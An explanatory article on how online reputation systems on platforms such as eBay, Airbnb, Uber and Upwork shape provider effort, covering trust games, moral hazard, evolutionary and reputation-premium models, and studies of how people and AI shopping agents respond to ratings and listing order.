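# Reputation systems and provider effort on online platforms: when ratings sustain good service and when they fail

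## What is a reputation system, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An online reputation system collects reports from people who have used a service, condenses them into a score, and shows the score to people who may use the service next. eBay, the auction site founded in 1995, owed much of its early growth to such a system, and almost every online marketplace since has adopted some version, including Airbnb for short lets, Uber for car rides and Upwork for freelance work. On all of these platforms, people pay strangers for something they cannot inspect in advance, often from someone they will never deal with again. The score helps a user (whoever chooses, pays and rates) pick a provider (the seller, host, driver or freelancer who does the job). Platforms also rely on it for the harder task of making good work pay better than cutting corners.

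A traveller searches Airbnb for a flat in Lisbon for three nights, and the site returns a list. According to Airbnb's *How search results work*, the order of the list depends most on quality, popularity, price and location, and guests' ratings and reviews count towards quality. She picks a flat and pays. Before she arrives, the host cleans it, either thoroughly or hastily. After her stay, she rates it from one to five stars overall, and separately for particulars such as cleanliness, check-in and the accuracy of the listing. As of 2024, according to Airbnb's *Star ratings for Hosts*, the average rating appears beside the listing's title in search results once three guests have rated it.

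*Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) presents an evolutionary model of platforms with four steps: listing, choice, service and rating. This order creates a problem. A traveller booking a room, for example, commits her money before the host decides how hard to work, and her rating comes too late to help her.

### The one-off trust game

Economists model this situation as a trust game, in which one person decides whether to hand over money and the other then decides whether to keep their side of the deal. Tadelis gives an example in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. A buyer values an item at $25 and would have to pay the $15 price before the seller sends it. The seller has no use for the item and would spend $5 on packing and posting it.

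| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not buy | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer pays, seller sends the item | $10 | $10 |
| Buyer pays, seller sends nothing | −$15 | $15 |

Suppose a buyer and seller meet once, nobody else hears of it, and the seller cares only about money. After receiving the buyer's $15, the seller ends up with $10 by sending the item or $15 by keeping it, and so keeps it. A buyer who anticipates this does not buy, so both end up with nothing, although an honest sale would have created $20 of value.

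The same structure covers any job where effort costs something. If a provider earns b from a job and doing it properly costs an extra c, high effort leaves b − c and low effort leaves b, so in a single anonymous transaction the provider always makes c more from low effort. In Tadelis's example b is $15 and c is $5. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model sales on a platform with the trust game. A cheating seller gains 1 and the cheated buyer loses 1, while in an honest sale each side gains r, which is less than 1. Tadelis's figures are the case r = 2/3, with $15 as the unit. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also start from the point that no transactions take place without a reputation system or other incentive.

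Real markets work better than this, partly because some people keep their promises anyway. Tadelis accounts for this by assuming that a seller is honest with probability p and opportunistic otherwise. A buyer who trusts the seller then expects to gain 10p − 15(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.6. So a one-off market can run on honesty alone if more than 60% of sellers are honest, and the opportunistic sellers then profit from the trust that the honest ones have earned.

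Poor service, such as a dirty flat, usually does less harm than outright theft, such as an empty parcel. Suppose poor service is still worth $17 to a user who pays $15. The user still buys, but gains $2 instead of the $10 that good service would have brought. The provider saves $5, and the user loses $8. Users can't prevent this by paying more for a promise of better work, because the provider has no reason to keep the promise once paid. On most platforms, this kind of skimping is more common than theft.

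### Hidden effort and hidden quality

Moral hazard is a provider's temptation to cut effort because the user cannot observe it before paying. Tadelis gives the example of an Airbnb host who could clean more thoroughly between stays but chooses not to.

Adverse selection is a different problem, in which users cannot tell good providers or goods from bad ones, and the difference exists before anyone decides how hard to work. For example, some hosts list a flat without mentioning a defect they know about, and cleaning harder would not fix it. In a 1970 article on the used car market, the economist George Akerlof showed how such hidden information can wreck a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a middling price, owners of good cars find it too low and withdraw, and the average quality of the remaining cars drops.

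In the trust game with honest and opportunistic sellers, the buyer faces both adverse selection, because she does not know which type of seller she is dealing with, and moral hazard, because an opportunistic seller can choose whether to cheat.

Ratings can help with either, so it is hard to tell which one they have improved. Imagine a platform with 100 hosts who each take ten bookings a month. Ten of the hosts never clean, and all their guests complain, so 100 of the 1,000 monthly stays end in a complaint. The platform then introduces ratings, and complaints fall to zero. The complaint record would be the same whether the ten bad hosts lost their bookings and left, with their guests going to the other ninety, or stayed and started cleaning.

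The right policy depends on whether bad hosts left or improved. If they left, the platform needed to identify them only once, and a careful check at sign-up might have worked as well. If they improved, they did so because the next guest would see their score, and they have reason to slip back once the score stops mattering. Only the second case shows that ratings raise effort. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow individual providers and see who exits, as economists did after eBay changed its feedback rules in 2008.

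### Why the same user need not come back

The oldest remedy for moral hazard is repeat business. A café that serves its regulars badly loses them, so the customers it treated badly are the ones who punish it. This works poorly for the Lisbon flat, because the traveller may not visit the city again for ten years and the host knows it.

A public record gives a host reason to clean for a traveller who may never return, because future guests will read her review. Game theorists speak of indirect reciprocity when cooperation lasts because third parties see how someone treated others and respond to it. As Tadelis notes, the seller need not meet the same buyer twice, provided the seller understands that future buyers will see today's conduct and give or withhold their business accordingly. The idea is much older than the internet. Tadelis points to the trade fairs of medieval Europe, where reputation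 helped merchants deal with people they had never met, and Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin point to the credit bureaus of nineteenth-century America, which let firms extend their trade across long distances.

Repeat business only requires customers to remember how a provider treated them. Indirect reciprocity also requires somebody to file a report, which takes time and mostly benefits strangers. The report has to be roughly true and reach later users, and those users have to act on it even though the provider never harmed them. If any of these steps fails, the provider has the same incentives as in a one-off transaction.

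Evidence from Eachnet, a Chinese auction site, suggests that public feedback can substitute for trust between people who know each other and help good sellers trade with strangers in new places. Eachnet ran from 1999 to 2003 and introduced buyer feedback in 2001, so the same market can be compared with and without it. Cai and colleagues (2014), whose study Tadelis summarises, examined a random sample of 125,135 sellers and almost two million listings. They used a seller's past completed sales as a proxy for reputation, since no scores existed in the early years. Sellers with better records had a larger share of repeat buyers, but that link weakened once feedback was introduced, and the same sellers began to sell more products in more regions. This evidence is only suggestive, because reputations were not assigned at random and Eachnet's buyers and sellers exchanged goods and money face to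 face, which left less room for cheating than a postal sale.

Some platforms count repeat business in a provider's public score. Upwork, for example, gives freelancers credit for long-term client relationships but does not lower the scores of those who have none.

### What platforms do with ratings in 2026

The simplest way to use ratings is to show them, and platforms summarize them differently. eBay displays a feedback score, which is the number of positive reports minus the number of negative ones, and the percentage of reports from the past twelve months that were positive. Tadelis gives the example of a laptop seller with a score of 21,814 and 99.2% positive reports. On Uber, riders and drivers give each other one to five stars, and before and during the trip riders see the average of the driver's last 500 ratings. According to Uber's *How star ratings work*, a low rating for something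 outside the driver's control, such as traffic, does not count. Upwork combines client feedback and the outcomes of past contracts into a percentage, the Job Success Score, which it calculates over six, twelve and twenty-four months and displays whichever result is best.

Platforms also use badges to mark their top providers. Airbnb labels some homes "Guest favorites" and lets guests search for those alone. Under the criteria in Airbnb's *Guest favorites and highlights*, a home needs at least five reviews in the past four years, and Airbnb also weighs cancellations and complaints to customer service. Homes in the top 1%, 5% and 10% carry a label, as do some in the bottom 10% after Airbnb has contacted the host about quality. Upwork's *Top Rated and Rising Talent* says that freelancers need a score of at least 90% for 13 of the last 16 weeks, among other conditions, to earn the Top Rated badge.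 eBay also badges its best sellers, but other members cannot see a seller's performance level unless it is Top Rated, according to eBay's *Seller performance overview*.

Ratings also affect which providers customers see. Better-rated homes tend to rank higher on Airbnb, though it gives new listings some help so that a lack of reviews doesn't keep them at the bottom. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, a high score moves freelancers up the search results, and a score below 79% can make new work harder to find. Uber matches riders and drivers itself, so ratings affect the matching instead of a search ranking. Its rewards programme requires drivers to keep their star ratings high and their cancellations low, and gives those above the entry tier priority for certain trip requests.

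The most severe penalty for poor ratings is removal from the platform. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) lets the company cut off a driver whose average falls below the city's minimum, with a warning as the average approaches it. The policy gives no figure, but Uber (2023) put the minimum for Minneapolis and St Paul at 4.5 stars. Airbnb's *Ground rules for home hosts* set no numerical cut-off. Airbnb first sends messages to hosts who receive low ratings, and reserves suspension or removal for repeated or severe violations. In 2024, however, it said it could close the account of a host whose ratings were below 99% of all others. A suspended home disappears from search and takes no new bookings, and Airbnb's *What happens if a listing or account is suspended, restricted or removed* rules out appeals on the ground that a guest's review was unfair. Upwork can stop a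 freelancer from bidding for new work after negative feedback from several clients. According to Upwork's *Our approach to negative feedback*, this happens to fewer than 2% of freelancers, who can appeal after six months.

eBay has gone another way, and largely separated its penalties from what buyers write. Its sellers in Britain and Ireland fall "Below Standard" if more than 2% of their transactions have defects, such as a sale that the seller cancelled, or if eBay has to settle more than 0.3% of them against the seller. Small numbers of cases do not count. The consequences include lower placement in search, higher fees and limits on selling, but eBay's *Seller levels and performance standards* states that feedback no longer affects the level. Feedback itself has become partly automatic. Since April 2025, under eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, a British seller receives a positive report for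 any tracked order that arrives on time, if the buyer has raised no problem and has left no feedback within a week. Buyers' opinions have not dropped out of the system altogether, since eBay still names sellers' ratings among the things that may shape search results.

A rating can affect a provider's income in three ways: users can see the score and go elsewhere, the platform can show the provider to fewer people, and the platform can remove the provider from the market. The incentive to make an effort depends on which of these apply. An Airbnb guest comparing twenty flats can respond to a slightly worse score by booking another, while an Uber rider, offered one driver, can do little except cancel. Removal is the harshest consequence, but it motivates only providers whose ratings are near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 4.5, a driver with an average of 4.9 over 500 trips could swap fifty five-star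 ratings for one-star ratings before reaching it. Until the average gets close to the cutoff, the driver's incentive to be careful has to come mainly from the risk that the platform will send trips to better-rated drivers instead.

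## How much must ratings sway demand before high effort pays?

Low effort saves a provider c on every job. A good rating outweighs that saving only if it brings enough extra jobs, and the number needed depends on how large c is relative to b, the revenue from a job. Smit and Santos model this along with how users choose providers and which providers the platform shows them. They built the model to study ratings biased against one group of providers, but the incentive is easier to see when every rating is correct.

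### A market of forty providers

The model has 40 providers and a practically unlimited number of users. Each provider has one of two habits, high effort or low effort, and one of two ratings, Good or Bad. The rating depends only on the provider's last job, and is Good if they did it properly and Bad if they skimped. Smit and Santos give two reasons for using two ratings instead of stars and decimals: platforms penalise providers who fall below some threshold, and real scores bunch so tightly near the top that users learn little from them beyond whether a provider meets it.

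A user who searches sees a list of k providers. The platform reserves k_G of the places for providers with a Good rating and fills the rest at random from all remaining providers, whatever their rating. The user then picks one provider from the list at random, with a weight of 1 for each Good provider and 1 − γ for each Bad one. If γ is 0.6, a Bad provider has a weight of 0.4, so the user is 2.5 times as likely to pick a given Good provider as a given Bad one. Users ignore ratings when γ is 0, and never pick a Bad provider when γ is 1 if the list includes a Good one.

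The platform controls k_G and the users control γ. Uber offers a rider one driver at a time, so k is in effect 1 and the whole incentive for high effort has to come from the platform's choice of driver.

Providers in this market do not calculate the best policy. They copy each other. At each step one provider, picked at random, compares average earnings with another random provider and takes over the other's habit with probability

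1 / (1 + e^(−β(u′ − u)))

where u is the provider's own earnings, u′ is the other's, and β sets how much the difference counts. If the two earn the same, the probability is one half. If the other earns more, and β times the gap comes to 1, the probability is 73%; if it comes to 5, it is above 99%. Smit and Santos aim for a product of around 1, so their providers tend to follow success but often get it wrong. About one step in 40, the provider ignores earnings altogether and switches habit at random.

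Because of these random switches, the market keeps moving between states (all 40 providers on low effort, 12 on high effort, and so on). Over a long enough run, the share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it started, and the model predicts these long-run shares. Smit and Santos call a group of providers "mostly cooperative" if all its members are on high effort at the same time for more than half the run. This is a demanding standard, because random switches keep moving individual providers to low effort. The results were qualitatively the same with 20 and with 80 providers.

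### Without a reputation system

If the platform reserves no places and users ignore ratings (k_G = γ = 0), every provider has the same chance of getting any job. Smit and Santos set b at 1.2 and c at 1, so a low-effort provider earns 1.2 per job and a high-effort provider earns 0.2. High-effort providers see low-effort peers earning six times as much and copy them, until low effort takes over the market.

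Providers also choose low effort in the one-off trust game, but buyers there stay away if they expect to lose money. In this model, users always hire somebody, however bad the service, so providers as a group lose no business when they all choose low effort. This assumption is more realistic when bad service means a dirty flat than when it means an empty parcel.

### How many more jobs a good rating must bring

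Let a high-effort provider get q_H jobs in some period and a low-effort provider q_L. The first earns q_H(b − c) and the second earns q_L × b. High effort pays when the first amount is larger, which means when

q_H / q_L > b / (b − c)

If b is 1.2 and c is 1, the right-hand side is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, so a careful provider needs six times as many jobs as a careless one to make the same profit.

Smit and Santos chose the severe requirement of six to represent services with thin margins and to make the platform's design choices stand out. Raising b or lowering c makes high effort easier to sustain. Tadelis's seller, whose effort costs a third of the price, needs only 1.5 times as many sales.

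If the platform reserves no places and the list is long, users' choices are the only incentive for effort. A Good provider then gets 1/(1 − γ) times as many jobs as a Bad one. High effort is profitable only if this ratio exceeds b/(b − c), which means that users' sensitivity to ratings, γ, must exceed the relative cost of effort, c/b.

| Effort cost as a share of revenue (c/b) | Jobs a careful provider needs for each job a careless one gets | Rating sensitivity (γ) needed, long list, no reserved places |
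|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 33% (Tadelis's seller) | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 83% (Smit and Santos) | 6 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.90 |

The number of jobs a provider needs to make high effort worthwhile rises slowly at first, then steeply, as effort takes a larger share of revenue. The provider needs twice as many jobs when effort takes half the revenue and ten times as many when it takes nine tenths. Ratings should therefore be least able to sustain quality in trades where doing the job properly leaves almost no profit.

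The rule assumes a long list, and user choice has less effect on a short one. Take a single careful provider in a large market where everyone else has a Bad rating. On any list of k that includes this provider, the total weight is 1 + (k − 1)(1 − γ), and the provider's chance of getting the job is 1 divided by that total. A typical Bad provider gets 1/k of the jobs from the lists they appear on. With γ at 0.9 and ten places on the list, the careful provider gets 10/1.9, or about 5.3, times as many jobs as a typical Bad provider. That is less than six, whereas the long-list rule gives ten. With twenty places, the ratio is 6.9. However sensitive users are, the careful provider can never get more than about k times as many jobs, because at most they win every list they appear on instead of one in k.

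The same ten-place list is harder on a lone slacker. If everyone else has a Good rating, the slacker gets about one job for every nine that a careful provider gets, so cutting corners is unprofitable. With these settings, a market where everyone works hard tends to stay that way, and so does a market where nobody does, so users who care about ratings can sustain good service where it is common without bringing it about where it is rare.

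### What reserved places add

Reserving places for well-rated providers multiplies the effect of user choice. Suppose the list has ten places, the platform reserves five for Good providers, γ is 0.6, and 20 of the 40 providers have a Good rating. Each Good provider has a 5 in 20 chance of a reserved place. The 15 who miss out compete with all 20 Bad providers for the other five places, so each of these 35 providers has a 1 in 7 chance. A Good provider therefore appears on about 36% of lists and a Bad provider on 14%, a ratio of 2.5. Users who see both are also 2.5 times as likely to pick the Good one. A Good provider thus gets 6.25 times as many jobs as a Bad one, just above the six times needed for high effort to pay.

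| Providers with a Good rating, out of 40 | Lists a Good provider appears on | Lists a Bad provider appears on | Jobs for a Good provider per job for a Bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 14% | 10 |
| 20 | 36% | 14% | 6.25 |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 5 |

This arithmetic simplifies Smit and Santos's formula by treating the total weight of a list as fixed. A Good provider adds more weight to a list than a Bad one would, so its chance of winning the list is slightly lower than the arithmetic implies. Correcting for this lowers the three ratios to about 9.8, 6.0 and 4.8, but the pattern is the same.

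The incentive weakens as good ratings become common, because only five places are reserved. Ten Good providers can share them comfortably, but thirty have to queue and spend most of their time competing with everybody else for the open places. In this example, high effort pays only while fewer than about 21 of the 40 providers have a Good rating. If few providers made a high effort at first, others would copy them until about half the market did, and the rest would keep cutting corners.

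A platform can fix this by reserving more places. With seven of the ten reserved instead of five, high effort still pays when 39 of the 40 providers have a Good rating. With all ten reserved, a Bad provider never appears once ten others have a Good rating, so γ no longer affects it. In Smit and Santos's simulations with ten places, γ at 0.6 and ratings biased against one group, reserving five places kept only the favoured group on high effort, while reserving all ten kept both groups there. Reserving places can therefore substitute for choosy users, provided that the ratings carry enough information to rank providers.

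### How strongly people respond to ratings

Smit and Santos vary γ instead of estimating it, so its real size has to come from other studies. None of those studies measures γ itself, because real users compare stars, prices and photographs instead of seeing a simple Good or Bad rating.

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large preregistered online experiment. When consumers agreed on which product was better, ratings steered them towards it and left them better off. When tastes differed, ordinary ratings did not help people find a product that suited them. Consumers mostly agree about effort, since nearly everyone prefers a clean flat, but a host's star average also reflects matters of taste such as decor and neighbourhood.

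The size of the response depends heavily on the gap in ratings. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people 50 pairs of products each from a mock online shop. Both products in a pair came from the same category, with ratings no more than 10 points apart out of 100 and prices no more than 50% apart. People were 5 percentage points more likely to choose the better-rated product, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Read as a split of 52.5% to 47.5%, that gives a γ of about 0.1. Cherep and colleagues also cite a field experiment on the furniture site Wayfair, in which an extra half star raised a product's sales by about 5%. At that rate, ratings would sustain effort only where it costs the provider almost nothing.

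But both results concern gaps between acceptable products. The model's γ describes how users treat a provider who has fallen below the bar, and the evidence there looks stronger. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) collects earlier estimates of what people will pay for better hotel reviews. In studies of posted prices, one extra point on a ten-point scale was worth $2 to $22 a night for a $250 room. In models fitted to real bookings, a platform rating point was worth anywhere from nothing to about $30. But one of those booking studies estimated that people would pay $99 a night more for a hotel rated above 4.5 stars than for one rated below 4. People seem to care little about small differences but pay much more to avoid a bad hotel, which is roughly how a threshold works.

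Position on the page affects people at an earlier stage. For *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu used a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its hotels. The order changed which hotels people clicked on, but not which one they booked after looking. She put the average effect of position at $1.92, lower than earlier estimates from data without such an experiment. This supports the way Smit and Santos separate the list from the choice, with the platform influencing which providers users see and users then judging them. It also suggests that k is small for people, since a provider far down the page is effectively left off the list.

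### How strongly AI shopping agents respond

Some users now let an AI shopping agent, a program built on a language model, search, compare and buy for them. For those jobs, γ is a property of the software, and researchers can measure it by showing the same agent thousands of slightly different pages.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached badges at random, 500 times in each of eight product categories. They estimated how much each feature affected the choices of three AI models. For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, raising the rating by 0.1 stars increased that chance to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1.

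These are large effects for a tenth of a star. On Allouah and colleagues' estimates, a gap of between 0.2 and 0.4 stars would make the higher-rated of two otherwise identical products six times as likely to be chosen as the other, the ratio needed for high effort to pay in the thin-margin market. But if most scores in a category are within 0.1 stars of each other, even GPT-4.1 would favour the higher-rated product by little more than two to one.

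The agents Cherep and colleagues tested also reacted far more strongly to ratings than people did. They gave the same product pairs to 17 models. For most of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points, compared with 5 for the human participants. The same conversion as before gives those models a γ of roughly 0.46 to 0.89. The sixfold ratio requires a gain of about 71 points, which only GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4 Mini reached.

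However, when Cherep and colleagues varied the gaps systematically, a full point of difference in rating rarely produced a significant preference. They concluded that the agents react more to the existence of a difference than to its size. A provider facing such customers gains a lot from a slight lead over a rival but little more from widening it.

Kireyev had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, one extra review point was worth between $68 and $1,071 a night on a $250 room, with a median of $269. Even the lowest figure was above the human per-point range. A model with a low dollar figure can still respond strongly to ratings. GPT-5.4's figure was only $107 because it was so sensitive to price, but its coefficients imply that if two hotels differed only by one review point, it would choose the better-reviewed one about 20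 times out of 21. The comparison with people is loose because human guests have not yet made choices on the same tasks.

These figures change with the instructions the model is given. Kireyev found that asking one model, Phi-4 Mini, to reason before answering cut the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had language models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. The models put more weight on ratings and price than Amazon's Buy Box does, the algorithm that picks the default seller and heavily favours goods that Amazon itself sells or ships. But when Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first, it took the cheapest offer 70% of the time instead of 48.4%. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, a single sentence about the user's priorities largely overrode every other consideration.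 A provider's reward for careful work may therefore depend on how users phrase their requests.

### Where listing order replaces ratings

Five of the 28 models Kireyev tested, all small ones that anyone can download, chose the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its reviews. For customers like these γ is zero, and whoever sets the order of the list determines which hotel they book. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Nano showed an 89-point preference for the product it viewed first, compared with 4 points for people.

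Better models have milder preferences about where a product appears on the page, but these preferences differ between models. All three of Allouah and colleagues' agents favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 liked the first column best, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top helped a product as much as an extra quarter of a star, and a product it chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so demand for sellers' products shifted without any change in their work or ratings.

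Other evidence points the opposite way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports low position bias for most language models and higher bias for people when the order of the options was random. The tasks and models differ, so the safest reading is that the strength of position bias depends on both. Providers therefore face an unstable incentive, because they cannot know which model the next customer will use.

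A longer list does not necessarily help agents compare more providers, either. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents order meals and hire contractors from other AI agents, most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in their search results. When the results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. According to Kireyev's summary, response speed had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Providers in such a market would gain more by spending money on faster replies than on better work.

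### What the model leaves out

In Smit and Santos's model, no providers join or leave, so all improvement comes from providers changing their habits. This isolates moral hazard but leaves out the other way ratings can raise average quality, by driving out bad providers.

They also assume that ratings adjust immediately to changes in effort. A provider who switches to high effort counts as having a Good rating straight away, before completing another job. On a platform that reserves every place for Good providers, a provider who slipped once might never get the job needed to regain that rating. The model therefore overstates how well very strict lists work.

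Real ratings also reflect more than one job. If an average covers the last 500 ratings, as on Uber, one star instead of five on a single job lowers it by 0.008. Even with an agent as sensitive to ratings as GPT-4.1 was in Allouah and colleagues' tests, that drop would cut a provider's odds of being chosen by only about 6%. Averaging over many jobs therefore reduces demand substantially for providers who habitually make low effort, but barely for those who lapse once. The condition that high effort must bring b/(b − c) times as many jobs applies only to habitual behavior.

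Apart from the bias they add on purpose, Smit and Santos assume that every user files a truthful report, so nobody forgets to rate, softens criticism out of politeness or makes a false complaint.

The model has no prices, so a good rating can only bring more jobs. In practice it can also bring a higher price. Allouah and colleagues estimate that when the buyer is the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, an extra 0.1 of a star would let a seller charge about a quarter more without losing any sales. If a careful provider in the thin-margin market could charge a quarter more, revenue per job would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 and profit from 0.2 to 0.5. To match a careless rival's profit, the provider would then need 2.4 times as many jobs instead of six times as many.

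For some providers, a higher price may be the only reward available for high effort. If a rival fills a fifth of the nights, a host with one flat cannot take six times as many bookings, because there are not enough nights. Smit and Santos put no limit on how many jobs a provider can take, so they overstate how much extra demand can help anyone whose calendar is nearly full.

Finally, the providers never think ahead. They compare what two habits earn now and copy the one that earns more, whereas a host tempted to skip the cleaning can weigh an hour saved today against the bookings they might lose next month after a bad review.

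## Why does the prospect of future customers keep a provider honest today?

A provider who thinks ahead compares what low effort saves on this job with the profit lost on later ones. The thin-margin provider in Smit and Santos's market earns 1.2 per job and spends 1 of that on doing it properly, so skimping once saves 1. If every user hears of it and nobody hires the provider again, the provider loses a profit of 0.2 on each later job. Doing the job properly is therefore more profitable only if more than five later jobs remain.

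Later jobs also count for less than this one, because money now is worth more than money next month and because the provider may give up the work. The discount factor, δ, accounts for both. It is today's value of one unit of profit from the next job, between 0 and 1. A profit of b − c on every later job is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds the saving c whenever δ is greater than c/b. The same ratio was the threshold for users' sensitivity to ratings in a market where providers copy whoever earns more. With b at 1.2 and c at 1, δ has to be above 0.83. A driver who expects another fare within ten minutes easily meets this condition. A driver with one chance in four of quitting after each job has a δ of at most 0.75, and gains by skimping.

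### A margin worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, turned this arithmetic into a general argument about markets. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty, and that word of mouth among buyers is perfect, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

Even then, firms cheat under ordinary competition, because it pushes the price of good work down to its cost, including what the owner could earn elsewhere. A firm that charges only that much loses nothing when its customers leave, so it takes the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check in advance, so firms supply only that.

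A provider therefore has reason to do good work only if the price is far enough above cost that the profit lost by cheating outweighs the gain. Raising the price also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheating firm collects the higher price too and can sell more at it. But it collects that price only once, while an honest firm collects it for as long as it trades. Klein and Leffler show that some price will be high enough unless a cheating firm can increase its sales enormously, by more than 20 times its honest output at an interest rate of 5% per period. They trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

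Only costs that a firm could recover by leaving count in this comparison. If a restaurant has spent money on a sign and a fitted kitchen that nobody else would buy, the owner can't recover that money by closing, so the restaurant can have a reason to serve good food even when its prices only just cover all its costs. Klein and Leffler explain advertising the same way, as money a firm gets back only by staying in business.

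*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) calculates how large a margin a seller with a good reputation needs to keep delivering good quality. The seller can deliver good quality forever, or deliver the worst quality once at the good-quality price and leave. The two plans are equally profitable when the price exceeds the cost of good quality by r × c, where c is the extra cost of good quality over the worst and r is the interest rate between one sale and the next. If the margin is smaller, the seller earns more by delivering the worst quality once and leaving.

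If sales are frequent, r is tiny. At 5% a year, a seller who saves $100 by skimping needs a premium of about one cent when selling daily, $5 when selling once a year and $65 when selling once in ten years. Slow discovery also raises the premium. If n sales go by before buyers find out about a lapse, the premium is roughly n times as large. If buyers notice low quality only one time in ten, it is ten times as large. A hidden safety defect in a rented flat is therefore much harder to deter through ratings than a dirty kitchen, even if both save the host the same amount.

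In Shapiro's model, newcomers have no reputation yet, so they must sell good quality at the price of the worst and lose c on the first sale. The later premiums repay that loss exactly, so sellers make no excess profit overall. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) describes the premium as compensation for the investment in a reputation. Shapiro also found that a higher legal minimum for quality lowers the premium, because sellers who exploit a good reputation can't cut quality as far. A platform that refunds buyers for parcels that never arrive probably lowers it for the same reason. A platform that raises its commission reduces the margin that keeps sellers honest, unless they can pass the increase on.

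In laboratory markets run by Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), sellers could cheat on quality and buyers had to trust them. When the experimenters fixed the price above the level that competing sellers had set, the sellers delivered higher quality and sold more, as the margin argument predicts. But a wide margin was not enough. Monopolists who set their own prices charged a lot and delivered low quality, and their quality rose when the experimenters forced the price down. This is probably because a monopolist's dissatisfied buyers have no other seller to go to.

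The temptation to cheat also grows with the value of the item. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) examined 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, where sellers can describe a card's condition themselves, pay an outside company to grade it, or make no claim. In their model, a seller gains more by misdescribing a more expensive card, but the damage to the seller's reputation depends only on how good it was. Reputation can therefore back a seller's description only up to a certain card value. This limit, which they call the "reputation-collateral bound", rises in proportion to the seller's reputation.

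The listings fit this pattern. Sellers paid for grading mostly on expensive cards, and those with better records began paying for it at higher card values. Among cards that sellers graded themselves, a one-unit rise in Kido and Ohtsubo's reputation score went with a selling price about 8% higher. Among professionally graded cards, it went with a price about 7% lower, although their model predicts no effect. These are only correlations, and sellers with long records differ from newcomers in many other ways. They still suggest that buyers see a good record as a limited guarantee, more reliable for a $20 card than for a $2,000 one.

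### A seller with a public record

Klein and Leffler's buyers never make mistakes, and their cheats never get a second chance. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, studied a market closer to eBay, in which careful work sometimes goes wrong and a bad rating is a setback instead of a death sentence. One seller stays in the market indefinitely. Each buyer buys once and never returns. Write q_H for the chance of a bad outcome after high effort and q_L for the larger chance after low effort (both are probabilities here, no longer numbers of jobs). Every sale goes through the same steps:

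1. The platform shows buyers x, the number of negative ratings among the seller's last N.
2. Buyers bid in an auction, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The second-highest bidder values a good outcome at v and a bad one at nothing, and bids v times the chance of a good outcome.
3. With the money already in hand, the seller chooses high effort, at a cost of c, or low effort, at no cost.
4. The buyer sees whether the outcome is good or bad, but not the effort behind it, and leaves a truthful rating. It replaces one of the N old ratings, picked at random.

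The random replacement is a simplification. It stands in for dropping the oldest rating, and it means that buyers need to know only x.

A seller saves c by skimping, so each negative rating must cost enough future income to offset that saving. The required loss is c/[δ(q_L − q_H)], where δ is the discount factor and q_L and q_H are the chances of a negative under low and high effort. This is more than c because low effort only raises the chance of a negative and because the loss comes later. In an example from the paper, high effort fails 10% of the time, low effort always fails, and δ is 0.999. If c is $10, each negative has to cost the seller $11.12.

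The price can fall only if buyers expect the seller to work less hard, and in the best equilibrium Dellarocas found, they are right. The seller always makes a high effort when the record is clean, and does so less often with each negative. In the example, the chance of high effort falls by 2.8 points per negative, from 100% with none to 72% with ten and 15% with thirty. The price starts at $13.50 and falls by 38 cents per negative. Each negative stays on the record for thirty sales on average, and thirty losses of 38 cents, slightly discounted, add up to the $11.12.

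### The two thresholds

That schedule works only if there is room for it. The price can't rise above what buyers pay for certain high effort, or fall below what they pay for certain low effort, and the distance between the two is (q_L − q_H)v. In the example this is $13.50, and thirty steps of 38 cents use up $11.44 of it. The steps fit whenever

v/c > [δ + N(1 − δ)] / [δ(q_L − q_H)²]

which is about 1.27 with these figures. So cooperation is possible if buyers value a good outcome at more than $12.72 when the effort costs $10.

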